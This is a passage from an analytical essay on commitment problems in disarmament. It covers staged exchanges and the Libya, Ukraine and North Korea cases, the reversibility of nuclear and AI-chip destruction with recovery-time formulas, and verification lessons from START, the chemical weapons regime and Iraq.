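| 7th | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 9th | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 10th | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Early payments need no outside enforcement, because the payer wants the remaining parts. At the tenth payment, the payer has nothing left to gain, so it will pay only if it has an outside stake above 12. If both sides know that the stake is only 10, the performing party will not carry out the tenth part, because it expects no payment. The ninth payment then becomes the last one, and the payer has the same reason to default on it. This logic extends to every earlier payment, so a performing party that follows it will not start.

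Dividing the bargain therefore cuts the necessary stake from 120 to 12, but some stake is still needed. A hundred payments of 1.2 would cut it to 1.2, but somebody has to verify each part before the payer pays for it. If each check cost 0.5, a hundred of them would cost 50, more than the 30 that the payer gains from the whole deal. The parties could also reverse the order, so that the payer pays before each part. The performing party could then keep the last 12 without doing the work, so it would be the one that needed an outside stake.

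#### When steps are unequal

Steps that look equal in an agreement may affect each side's power unequally. In a later paper, Fearon asked whether one small concession must lead to many more, or even to the loss of everything. As Powell describes Fearon's model, states never fight over such concessions as long as each one changes the chance of victory only slightly. But the stronger side keeps demanding as much as the weaker side will give up rather than fight, so the weaker side avoids war but never gets much in return for its concessions.

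If one concession makes a large difference, the weaker side may fight instead. Powell shows that when war would destroy a fraction d of what the two sides dispute, and both care a great deal about the future, fighting is certain if the concession shifts the chance of victory by more than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a fifth, the threshold is a quarter. Negotiators who want to divide an act into safe steps should keep each step well below this threshold. That is difficult with nuclear weapons, because a state loses very little protection when it goes from a thousand warheads to nine hundred but almost all of it when it goes from ten to none.

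#### What cannot be paid in instalments

A promise not to attack cannot be split into ten instalments the way money and fuel can. Suppose that the payer in the example had promised to leave the other side alone instead of promising money, and that it would gain 120 by breaking this promise. The performing party has some protection while it still has some weapons. After the tenth step it has neither, the promise is still owed in full, and the party's safety again depends on an outside stake above 120. Instalments can ensure that a state is paid for disarming, but they do very little to protect it afterwards.

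### Libya

In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with the United States and Britain, Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Within three months, American crews had removed centrifuge parts, missile components, the uranium gas that centrifuges enrich, and bomb designs that Libya had bought from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

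No treaty stated what Libya would receive. George W. Bush said publicly that leaders who gave up such weapons would find an open path to better relations with the United States, but this statement of policy created no legal duty. He largely kept to it. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004, and in 2006 it restored full diplomatic relations and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

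Libya still thought that the rewards came slowly. To protest, it halted the shipment to Russia of its remaining highly enriched uranium, about five kilograms in spent reactor fuel, in November 2009. American diplomatic cables that later leaked describe the alarm this caused, since the material sat in lightly guarded transport casks. Libya released the shipment after about a month, which left it with nothing comparable to withhold.

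An uprising began in Libya in February 2011. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and the United States and Britain, which had negotiated the disarmament, joined an air campaign that helped the rebels win. Rebels killed Gaddafi that October. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry had described the 2003 agreement as a trick to disarm Libya before invading it.

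That reading overstates what Libya gave up. It had ordered parts for about 10,000 centrifuges but had assembled only a few small test groups, and it told international inspectors that it had never enriched uranium. Western intelligence agencies had also penetrated its supplier. Gaddafi might not have had a usable weapon by 2011 even if he had kept trying. No one had promised not to intervene if he put down a revolt, so it is hard to identify a promise that the intervention broke.

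Libya is weak evidence that giving up a nuclear deterrent invites attack, because it never had one. It is better evidence that vague promises of reward are unreliable. The Bush administration's goodwill did not bind its successor, and the 2003 bargain made no provision for a crisis in which the governments that promised the rewards would want Gaddafi gone. Fairly or not, other governments have concluded that a state that disarms may later be attacked by those who rewarded it, and a state that believes this will ask for more before it disarms.

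### Ukraine

Ukraine gave up far more. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles with more than 1,800 warheads, and about 2,600 shorter-range nuclear weapons, according to Euromaidan Press (2014). All the shorter-range weapons had gone to Russia by May 1992, before Ukraine had obtained much in return. Its government then bargained over the rest.

Part of that bargain followed Schelling's pattern. In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed that, within ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia and Russia would send Ukraine's nuclear power stations fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The exchange went broadly as planned, and the last warheads left in mid-1996.

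OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum* recounts that Ukraine's parliament voted in November 1994 to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Parliament required that the nuclear powers first give Ukraine security guarantees in an international legal document. Three weeks later, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994) with Ukraine in Budapest.

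The Budapest Memorandum has six paragraphs. In the first three, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States undertake to respect Ukraine's borders, not to threaten or use force against it and not to coerce it economically. In the fourth, they promise to seek immediate help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council, but only in response to aggression in which nuclear weapons are used. In the fifth, they promise not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, except in response to an attack Ukraine makes alongside a nuclear power. The sixth requires all four states to consult if a question arises about these commitments. No paragraph commits anyone to defend Ukraine or sets a penalty for a breach.

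Even the title was a compromise. The English text uses "assurances" because American negotiators thought "guarantees" implied a military commitment like the one NATO members have. The Russian and Ukrainian texts, which are equally valid, use the ordinary word for guarantees.

Lawyers disagree about whether the memorandum is a binding treaty. Grant (2014), in *The Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994*, explains that the International Court of Justice decides such questions mainly from a document's wording and the circumstances in which the parties drew it up. In a case between Qatar and Bahrain, the court treated signed minutes of a meeting as binding even though Bahrain's foreign minister said he had meant only to record a political understanding. It also did not accept that late registration with the United Nations deprived the minutes of legal force. That helps Ukraine, which registered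 the memorandum only in October 2014.

The answer would have made little practical difference. In the memorandum's second paragraph, the signatories "reaffirm their obligation" not to use force, which already bound Russia under the UN Charter. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 anyway. When Ukraine invoked the duty to consult, the American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris, but Russia would not take part. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later claimed that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons, but the memorandum's first three paragraphs contradict this. In February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country. The United States and Britain sent weapons and imposed sanctions, which the memorandum did not require, but neither sent troops to fight.

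The usual counterargument is that Ukraine never had a deterrent to give up. Ukraine repeatedly claimed to own the weapons, but Moscow kept operational control and held the codes. Ukrainian engineers could probably have bypassed the codes eventually, but Ukraine would then have had to maintain ageing warheads without Russian factories. The long-range missiles were designed to reach America and were poorly suited to deterring a neighbour. Trying to keep the weapons would also have isolated Ukraine while its economy was collapsing.

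For these reasons, the shift in power was smaller than the number of warheads suggests. Ukraine traded away an option to become a nuclear power, at an uncertain cost, rather than a working arsenal. But the option was valuable enough for Washington and Moscow to bargain over it for years, and after 1996 Ukraine had nothing similar with which to make Russia keep its promises. Russia refrained from a military attack for almost twenty years, when an attack would have badly damaged its relations with Europe and the United States. Its leaders broke the promise in 2014, when they decided that Crimea was worth that damage.

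### North Korea

North Korea acted as though it had anticipated the problem. In 2005 it agreed with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States on a joint statement that it would abandon its nuclear weapons under the principle of "action for action". In 2007 it agreed to disable its main plutonium facilities, at Yongbyon, and to declare all its nuclear programmes. The others promised energy aid equal to a million tonnes of heavy fuel oil, and the United States promised to move towards removing North Korea from its terrorism list. These were all political agreements, with no court or penalty to enforce them.

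In June 2008 North Korea delivered a declaration, and the next day it blew up the cooling tower of the Yongbyon reactor in front of foreign television crews. The demolition was easy to verify. But the reactor remained, as did the separated plutonium and whatever bombs North Korea had built since its first nuclear test in 2006.

The Americans wanted an agreement on how to verify the declaration before they removed North Korea from the list, so in August North Korea stopped disabling the site. The Americans took the country off the list in October, but the talks broke down in December because North Korea would not accept the inspection terms in writing. By then about three quarters of the promised energy aid had arrived, and Japan was withholding its share over North Korea's past abductions of Japanese citizens. In April 2009, after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch, North Korea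 expelled the inspectors, and in May it tested a second bomb. By 2013 the reactor was running again with a different cooling system.

Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, count North Korea's conduct from 1992 to 2009 as a long series of violations. They suggest that the most critical cause of non-compliance may be that one side has more at stake than the other. Kim Jong-il believed his regime's survival was at stake, while the United States moved from threats to inducements after a 1994 agreement. The three authors acknowledge choosing only cases in which a party broke the rules, so their study cannot show how often such agreements succeed. Their point about stakes also explains why North Korea chose to give up the cooling tower, since a government that thinks its weapons keep it alive will part with only what it can do without.

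On this reading, the instalments served the limited purpose that Schelling gave them. Each side could stop when it thought the other had cheated, before it had lost much. North Korea had given up a tower and some months of work, and the others had given fuel. The instalments could not achieve complete disarmament, because the last one would have left North Korea without weapons and dependent on American restraint. No payment on offer was large or secure enough to compensate for that.

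### Devices that protect the performing party

Negotiators have other ways to make payment more certain. Most work well for money and poorly for security.

With *escrow*, a neutral party holds the payment and releases it when the act is complete. The United States and Iran ended the hostage crisis this way in January 1981. Nearly $8 billion in frozen Iranian assets went into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank, which could release it once Algeria had certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran. Escrow works only if the neutral party stays neutral. In September 2023 Iran freed five American prisoners as $6 billion of its oil revenue moved to restricted accounts in Qatar. A few weeks later, after Hamas attacked Israel, American officials told members of Congress that Iran would not be able to draw on the money for the time being, and Iran could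 not take the prisoners back. Escrow also cannot hold a decision not to invade.

A *third-party guarantee* adds a stronger state that will punish the other party if it breaks its promise to the disarmed state. But the guarantor has its own commitment problem, because fighting for another state is expensive and the disarmed state has little left to offer in return. Schelling suggests that defence treaties between strong and weak states are useful because they give up "an embarrassing freedom of choice", and that a small force of troops who cannot escape makes a promise to resist more believable. Ukraine got neither a defence treaty nor troops, and one of its three guarantors was also the state most likely to attack it. Stationing troops solves more of the problem than signing a treaty does, but the guarantee then depends on a continuing deployment that a later government can end.

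In a *simultaneous exchange*, neither side has to act first and wait for the other. This works well when each side's part is a one-time act, as in a prisoner swap, but it is impossible if one side destroys its missiles this year and the other must protect it for the next thirty. Under the INF Treaty, the United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, over the same three years and under each other's inspection. Neither side was ever disarmed while the other still had its full stock, and once the missiles were gone, neither owed the other anything more in return for destroying them.

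Schelling writes that two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to make the island useless so that neither can go back on its word. A payer could similarly demolish a base near the performing party's border or withdraw the forces an invasion would need. It could rebuild the base or send the forces back, but the delay would give the other side some warning.

The *automatic return of sanctions*, which the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included, protects the side offering benefits rather than the side that disarms. It lets the first side withdraw the benefits if the disarming side cheats. The disarming side would have equivalent protection if it could get its weapons back when the other side cheats, which is possible only if it never fully destroyed them. North Korea kept this protection by demolishing the cooling tower and going no further. The side offering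 benefits has good reason to dislike such arrangements, because it wants an act that is hard to undo. It will offer more for a more permanent act, but that permanence leaves the disarming side less able to respond if the benefits don't arrive.

### A state asked to destroy its chips first

An agreement that required one state to destroy its AI chips before others did would have the same weakness. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It concludes that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state succeeds. One-sided chip destruction would create, by agreement, the shift in power that leads states to fight in Fearon's argument. A government that expected advanced AI to decide the balance of power would be in the same position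 as Powell's performing party when the payer's minimum is 8, and it would refuse.

States can destroy chips in batches and in parallel, which is an advantage over cooling towers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a larger power has 10 million AI chips, a smaller one has 2 million, and both agree to destroy a tenth of their original stock in each of ten rounds. If the smaller power goes first each time, it is only modestly exposed at the beginning. Its first batch moves the ratio between the two stocks from 5 to 1 to about 5.6 to 1, and the larger power's batch then restores it. In the ninth round, the smaller power's batch moves the ratio to 10 to 1. In the tenth, the smaller power has no chips left, while the larger one still has a million and no need to continue.

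The order of cuts matters most in the final round. If the larger power goes first, it briefly has no chips while the smaller has 200,000, which is a smaller imbalance than the million to none that would result if the smaller power went first. An agreement would probably leave some chips for civilian use, but the same reasoning applies to the minimum number of chips a state needs to train an advanced model. With equal percentage cuts, the smaller power reaches that minimum first, so it has reason to demand that the larger power cut faster in the later rounds.

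Some forms of compensation other than matching destruction would be more reliable for the smaller state than others. Money could arrive batch by batch as the chips were destroyed. Access to AI services hosted in the provider's own data centres would be much less secure, because the provider could cut it off within minutes. A promise not to exploit an AI lead would resemble the promises in the Budapest Memorandum, because it would still have to be kept in full after the last chip was destroyed.

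The sacrifice might be smaller than it looks for two reasons. First, chips become outdated within a few years, so a state that destroys its current stock loses only a few years of use if it can buy new ones should the agreement collapse. It may be unable to do so if its suppliers are on the other side of the agreement. Second, a nuclear-armed state would still have its nuclear weapons after destroying its chips, unlike Libya and Ukraine after they disarmed. Those weapons would protect it as long as its government believed that no AI system could find its submarines or disable its missiles. A state with neither chip factories nor nuclear weapons would have the strongest case for refusing to go first.

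## How long a one-time act lasts

What a state gives up by disarming, and what its rivals gain, both depend on how soon it could rearm. This reversal time is rarely a single number, since a disarmed state could be weeks away from its first weapon but years away from its hundredth. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, argues that for a country to "have" the bomb means having a schedule of how many weapons its government could produce, and by when. He compares this to Switzerland, which does not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The United States took about five years to build its first two nuclear weapons. India, which already knows how, might need a few weeks or less.

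### What determines reversal time

A one-time act is quickest to reverse if some of the old stock survives, either in a declared reserve or in hiding. Hiding it may not be hard. Schelling points out that the plutonium for one bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator.

If nothing survives, the state needs factories, materials and people who know how to build the weapons. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025) says that experts commonly regard weapons-grade nuclear material as the key element. Eliminating missiles and aircraft is less promising, because almost all of them can also carry conventional weapons and states are unlikely to scrap them all.

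Only part of a state's know-how fades. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, distinguishes what people can write down from *tacit knowledge*, which they acquire only by doing the work. Manuals can last for decades in an archive, but tacit knowledge disappears when experienced staff retire and nobody replaces them. The American nuclear weapons establishment began to lose it in the 1990s, although the government had no plan to disarm. Senior officials lost interest in nuclear policy and fewer officers wanted a nuclear career, until the government acted to reverse the decline. Ritchie borrows the term "weak decline" for a technology that is out of use while its equipment, staff and institutions remain. In "strong decline", these have deteriorated so far that a state would have to relearn much of the craft.

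Political obstacles also delay rearmament. A government has to decide to rearm, win support at home and accept sanctions or worse from abroad. These obstacles may put off the decision for decades, but they are the least dependable part of reversal time because a war could end the government's reluctance overnight.

Some of these delays overlap, so the total is shorter than their sum. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government needs 6 months to decide. It then rebuilds its factory in 36 months, and over the same period produces new material in 24 months and trains staff in 18. Assembly takes another 6 months. The total is 48 months because the factory takes the longest of the three overlapping tasks. Destroying more material, so that replacing it took 36 months instead of 24, would not lengthen the total. A hidden cache of finished weapons would make most of the 48 months irrelevant.

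### Permanence as a matter of degree

No act of disarmament is strictly permanent. Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, argues in *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* (2024) that if people could build nuclear weapons from scratch once, they could do it again, and more easily, because everyone now knows it can be done. He therefore thinks the word "irreversibility" is dishonest. Most scholars keep the word but treat irreversibility as a matter of degree.

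A 2011 study by VERTIC, a British research organisation, described five possible end states for nuclear disarmament. They range from dismantling warheads but keeping the components, which is the easiest to reverse, to giving up both the weapons and the means of producing them, which is the hardest. Ritchie extends the range to include giving up nuclear power stations and nuclear-powered submarines, because a state with either could rearm sooner than a state with neither. The most durable form of disarmament would therefore require states to give up civil nuclear energy, which is a right protected by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

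Mayhew and colleagues also note that the measures furthest along the spectrum, which give the most confidence, require the most intrusive inspections and a great deal of money. They conclude that disarmament is a process that states must maintain long after the last weapon is gone, through verification, a willingness to respond to rearmament and an international climate in which nobody wants the weapons back.

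### The irreversibility paradox

States want their rivals' disarmament to last, but they want to be able to undo their own if the world becomes more dangerous. *The Irreversibility Paradox* examines how negotiators handle this conflict and finds that they most often use withdrawal clauses.

A state that invokes the usual withdrawal clause decides for itself whether events are extraordinary enough to justify leaving. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It announced its decision in December 2001 and cited missile and terrorist threats from countries and groups outside the treaty. North Korea invoked one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. The United States cited Russian cheating when it left the INF Treaty in 2019.

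A withdrawal clause makes a promise easier to abandon, but a state that has cut up its missiles still has to replace them after it leaves. If it obeys the law until the notice period ends, its rivals have the notice period plus the reversal time to prepare. For a state that has only refrained from building, the reversal time may be very short.

The article compares six arrangements: the Biological Weapons Convention, the INF Treaty, New START, the 2015 Iran deal, the US–Russian plutonium agreement and the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. In the last, begun in 1991, Washington and Moscow each announced cuts in shorter-range nuclear weapons without a treaty or any verification. The cases differ in membership, in whether they destroyed weapons or banned them, and in how they ended. The article concludes that the longest-lasting agreements were more flexible, usually through withdrawal clauses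 or end dates. Flexible terms made it easier to win support at home and let states adapt as circumstances changed.

This is plausible, but the six cases cannot establish it because they differ in too many respects to separate the effect of flexibility from that of the number of parties, the type of weapon or relations between the governments. Withdrawal clauses are also too common to explain why some treaties lasted longer than others. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles and had no end date, yet it lasted 31 years, about twice as long as New START. In 2023, the two researchers judged that only the Biological Weapons Convention was still in force and working relatively well. But the Soviet Union violated that treaty for most of two decades, so an agreement can remain in force without restraining its parties. An undemanding treaty may also last because it gives states little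 reason to leave. The article calls its method a "first cut" and suggests that later studies compare agreements with the same parties and similar limits.

### The plutonium agreement

In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of plutonium no longer needed for defence, an act that was supposed to be very hard to reverse. Clements, Lyman and von Hippel, in *The Future of Plutonium Disposition*, cite Barack Obama's estimate that the combined 68 tonnes was enough for about 17,000 nuclear weapons. They write that the agreement, called the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, was partly meant to show other countries that the large cuts in warheads after the Cold War were permanent. Dismantling a warhead leaves its plutonium available for a new one, so disposing of the plutonium would lengthen the reversal time.

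Both countries planned to mix the plutonium with uranium to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel and burn it in reactors. This would change the plutonium's composition and leave what remained inside highly radioactive spent fuel. *Disposition of Excess Russian Weapon HEU and Plutonium* (Diakov, 2012) reports that neither side had begun disposal more than eleven years after the signing. Russia completed a fuel plant. The American plant ran far over budget, and in 2016 the Obama administration proposed to abandon the plant and instead dilute the plutonium with other materials and bury it in a New Mexico salt formation.

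Russia objected that somebody could dig up diluted plutonium and purify it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, accepts that dilution is less secure than MOX, because used MOX fuel has a radiation barrier that lasts about 300 years. It adds that the salt should slowly close around the buried drums. The agreement required Russia's consent to a new method, and the United States moved ahead without waiting for that consent. The State Department nevertheless found in 2018 that neither country had violated the agreement, although both had missed a non-binding target to begin disposal that year, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor*.

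Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the U.S.-Russian plutonium agreement in October 2016, citing unfriendly American actions. RFE/RL's *Putin Signs Law Suspending U.S.-Russian Plutonium Agreement* reported that the law's preconditions for resuming included an end to American sanctions and a reduction of US forces in newer NATO countries, neither of which concerned plutonium. In October 2025 he signed a law ending Russia's participation.

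The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, argues that the agreement was never legally in force because Russia never officially published its 2011 ratification law. IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) also notes that Putin's 2016 decree barred any military use of the plutonium, and that the new law did not revoke this ban. Russia thus abandoned the one-time act but apparently still has a continuing restraint, which it imposed on itself and could lift by another decree.

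American plans also changed again. The dilution programme was due to run until 2049, fifteen years after the burial site was scheduled to stop operating, according to the National Academies' *Disposal of Surplus Plutonium at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2018). In May 2025 Donald Trump ordered the programme halted, except where the government had legal obligations to South Carolina. In June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) said it was negotiating with five companies that might turn nearly 20 tonnes of surplus plutonium into reactor fuel or use it in research. Three Democratic members of Congress had objected that giving such material to private industry would increase the risk of proliferation, according to Nilsen's *The Trump administration is working on a deal to give weapons-grade plutonium* (2026). If the companies use the plutonium as fuel, they will do roughly what the United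 States promised in 2000, but for commercial reasons and outside any agreement with Russia.

Most of the 68 tonnes therefore still exists, and technical obstacles do not keep it out of weapons. Both countries have far more weapons-grade plutonium than they need. In an interview for *The Irreversibility Paradox*, the Russian nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig said such arrangements have held because of this lack of demand. If either country decided to build many more warheads, the plutonium would be ready.

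### Keeping the ability to rebuild

The American and Russian governments kept this plutonium largely by accident and delay. Some strategists think disarmed states should deliberately keep the ability to rebuild their weapons. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) traces the idea to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan for an international authority to run all dangerous nuclear plants and spread them across several countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs, so the first would gain no lasting advantage. Jonathan Schell revived the idea in 1984, arguing that "factory would deter factory" if nuclear weapons were abolished but states were allowed to stay ready to make them.

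Retained capacity may also make a state more willing to disarm. Ford argues that the United States would have cut its deployed arsenal much more slowly after the Cold War if it had not kept some retired warheads in storage. Nobody can test this claim, and Ford had defended the policy as an official. But the policy fits the paradox, since the reserve made the cuts less permanent and therefore easier to accept.

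Schelling thinks a world that relied on such readiness would be "nervous". In a crisis, each government would expect the others to start rebuilding and would hurry to finish first. The winner could then threaten its rivals or bomb their facilities before they caught up. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz doubted that factories deter anyone, since only finished weapons can strike back, and he expected states to compete over how fast they could rebuild. An aggressor might also seize territory and establish itself there before its victim had a weapon.

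Michael Mazarr, who edited a 1997 book on such "virtual arsenals", replied that states were very unlikely to plan to launch weapons as they reassembled them. Ford finds this unconvincing unless the losing side's ability to rebuild could survive an attack. Otherwise, the winner would have a strong reason to strike, regardless of its official plans.

The timing of the race can be put in a simple formula. Suppose one state starts to rebuild and needs T₁ months. Its rival notices after D months, starts at once and needs T₂ months. If the rival finishes later, the first state is the only one with weapons for

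D + T₂ − T₁

months. If both need 24 months and the rival notices after three, the monopoly lasts three months. If both need only four months, it still lasts three, but the rest of the world has one month between discovery and the first weapon instead of 21. If the first state needs 24 months and its rival needs 30, the monopoly lasts nine.

If both sides can rebuild quickly, their speed therefore leaves less time for diplomacy without shortening the monopoly. Retained capacity is reassuring when both sides would take about as long to rebuild, their facilities could survive an attack, and each would quickly notice if the other started rebuilding. States have to maintain these conditions for as long as they stay disarmed.

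### How long destroying AI chips would last

An agreement to destroy AI chips would remove the existing stock, but factories could make more chips, and researchers could find methods that need fewer. Nobody can withdraw a method that others have copied, and researchers would keep their tacit knowledge as long as they kept working in the field.

The effect of research alone is easy to calculate. Suppose a share s of the world's AI computing power survives, nobody makes new chips, and better methods multiply what each chip can achieve by a every year. After t years the surviving chips can do what s × aᵗ of the original stock could do on the day of the destruction. They match the whole original stock when s × aᵗ = 1, which gives

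t = ln(1/s) / ln a

If the parties destroy 90 per cent, s is 0.1 and the delay is ln 10 / ln a years. That is about 2.1 years at the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues take from past trends, and about 1.3 years at a sixfold gain. Destroying 99 per cent would only double these figures, because each tenfold cut adds the same delay.

Destroying most of the chips would probably make the delay longer than the formula estimates, because researchers need chips to test new methods and would progress more slowly. But the formula could also overestimate the delay, because it assumes that the largest training run uses the same share of the world's chips as before. The world has millions of AI chips, far more than a leading run uses, so a government that gathered enough of the surviving tenth in one place might repeat today's largest run straight away. Destruction on this scale therefore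 guarantees a delay only if the parties also limit the use of the remaining chips.

New production shortens the delay much further. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had been growing about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, factories are adding capacity at a rate of about 1.2 times the existing stock per year. If they continued at a share q of that rate after the destruction, the world would recover its original capability when

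(0.1 + 1.2qt) × aᵗ = 1

The table shows how long this would take after the destruction of 90 per cent of computing power, if inspectors had found every chip.

| Chip production afterwards | No better methods | Methods improve 3× a year | Methods improve 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 25 months | 15 months |
| 10% of the current rate | 7.5 years | 15 months | 11 months |
| 50% of the current rate | 18 months | 8 months | 6 months |
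| Current rate | 9 months | 5 months | 4 months |

If factories keep producing at their current rate, destroying nine tenths of the world's AI computing power sets capability back by less than a year, even if research stops completely. If production stops but research continues, the setback is one or two years. Only restrictions on both production and research could make it last much longer. These figures are rough, and they assume that production stays level, although it has been rising quickly.

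States would also recover at different speeds. A state with its own advanced chip factories, or with first claim on a supplier's output, could restock months before a state that relies on imports. In the formula for the rebuilding race, that difference is T₂ − T₁. A state that expected to restock later would have good reason to insist on production limits before it destroyed anything.

Parties could turn part of the limit on production into another one-time act by dismantling the factories and the industry that equips them, which could cause the delay of a decade or more that Scher and colleagues expect. But the same industry makes processors for phones, cars and ordinary computers, so governments are more likely to monitor it than to dismantle it. There is nothing comparable to destroy in research. Destroying chips would cause a delay of months or a few years, and any longer delay would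 depend on states continuing to restrain chip production and research.

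## Verifying a one-time act

The estimates of how long chip destruction would delay AI progress assumed that inspectors had found every chip. Finding every chip is much harder than watching a party destroy the known ones. Arms inspectors have decades of practice at confirming that a party has destroyed everything it declared, but a far weaker record of finding what it did not declare.

### From declaration to debris

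The procedure starts with the baseline declaration. Muti, Christopher and Stott (2023), in *The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that all later checks depend on it and that inspectors should examine it early so that a state cannot set aside an undeclared stockpile before the cuts begin. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 to reduce their long-range nuclear forces, required each side to list its missiles, launchers and bombers by type and location. In the first months after the treaty took effect, inspectors toured the declared sites and checked the lists against what they saw.

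Inspectors also have to identify each item, because otherwise a party could present a dummy or show them the same missile twice. Under START I, every missile built for a mobile launcher carried its own serial number, which the treaty called a unique identifier. New START required one for every missile and bomber it covered.

The next step is *custody*, which means making sure that the item an inspector identified is the one that reaches the place of destruction. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, inspectors take an inventory at the storage site and can seal the containers. They check the containers again on arrival at the destruction plant.

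START I set specific rules for destroying weapons. To eliminate a bomber, its owner had to cut off the tail, detach the wings and cut the rest of the fuselage in two where the wings had joined it. To eliminate a missile silo, the owner had to dig it out to a depth of at least eight metres or blow it up to a depth of at least six. The owner then had to leave the remains in the open for 90 days so the other side could check them by satellite without visiting.

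Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors stay in a destruction plant while it operates, because satellites cannot check the remains of a chemical. The inspectors measure what goes in and sample what comes out. The samples matter because a half-finished process can leave behind ingredients for making the agent again. Mustard agent treated with hot water, for example, turns mostly into thiodiglycol, which a chemist can turn back into mustard, so the plant has to dispose of the thiodiglycol too. By July 2023, when the United States destroyed its last munition, inspectors had verified the destruction of all the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent that members had declared.

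### Why the list is the weak point

Inspectors can test whether the items on a list are real by checking a random sample. If a share f of the listed items is missing or fake, the chance that n random checks will turn up at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a site declares 100,000 items and 1 per cent of them are fake. Checking 300 at random gives inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding a fake, and a site ten times as large would need hardly any more checks. But if the owner has another 1,000 items in a warehouse it never mentioned, inspectors could check all 100,000 declared items and learn nothing about the undeclared ones.

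Inspectors looking for unlisted items need evidence from outside the list, such as purchase records, interviews with former staff, soil samples and visits to undeclared sites. The most useful check is often a production account, in which inspectors estimate how much a state ever made and subtract what it can show it used, lost or destroyed. Anything left over may be hidden.

Production accounts contain errors, and in a large programme even a small percentage error is a large quantity. When the United States published the history of its plutonium stock in 1996, its books and its measured inventory differed by 2.8 tonnes, out of about 111 tonnes made or acquired. That is enough for several hundred bombs. The government plausibly attributed the gap to causes such as imprecise measurement and plutonium stuck in pipes, but a foreign inspector could not have ruled out a hidden reserve.

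### Iraq: destruction without witnesses

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors oversee their destruction. Iraq declared only some of them in April 1991. That summer it secretly destroyed much of the rest and kept few records. It admitted in March 1992 that it had done this with missiles and chemical weapons, but did not admit having filled weapons with biological agents until August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected. Kamel told inspectors that he had ordered everything destroyed, but they could not treat his word as proof.

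How much Iraq could later prove depended on what was still in the ground. Inspectors dug up engine parts and other remnants, which accounted for 83 of the 85 missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed. By March 2003 they had also identified the remains of 128 of the 157 bombs that Iraq said it had built for biological agents. Iraq also said it had made about 8,500 litres of one such agent, anthrax, and got rid of it in 1991, but soil samples could show only that somebody had dumped anthrax at a site, not how much. In January 2003, two months before the United States invaded, the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that he had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq had destroyed the anthrax.

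Iraq had also obstructed inspectors for years, which American officials took as a sign that it still had weapons. Drawing on evidence assembled by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman instead attribute the obstruction to fears for the security of Saddam and his regime. They write that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States was running a covert campaign to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons also handled Saddam's personal security, and he lived in the palaces that inspectors wanted to search. Almost all of the obstruction took place at sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to inspectors would endanger the regime.

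American analysts had little direct evidence that Iraq was still pursuing weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, the analysts based that conclusion almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq was good at hiding things, finding nothing was weak evidence that it had stopped.

Scholars disagree about whether any inspections could have settled whether Iraq had disarmed. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro hold that inspectors could not prove a negative. Coe and Vaynman reply that sufficiently intrusive and permanent inspections would have done so, and they point to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion. The Survey Group's conclusions support both sides to some extent. It established that Iraq had no stockpiles of consequence and had not restarted its nuclear programme. But it could conclude only that Iraq had probably destroyed its bulk biological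 agent, even though the country was under occupation and many of its weapons scientists were available for questioning. Even intrusive inspections that reveal a good deal about a state's current activities cannot establish how much agent it destroyed in the past if nobody measured the amount beforehand.

### South Africa: records instead of witnesses

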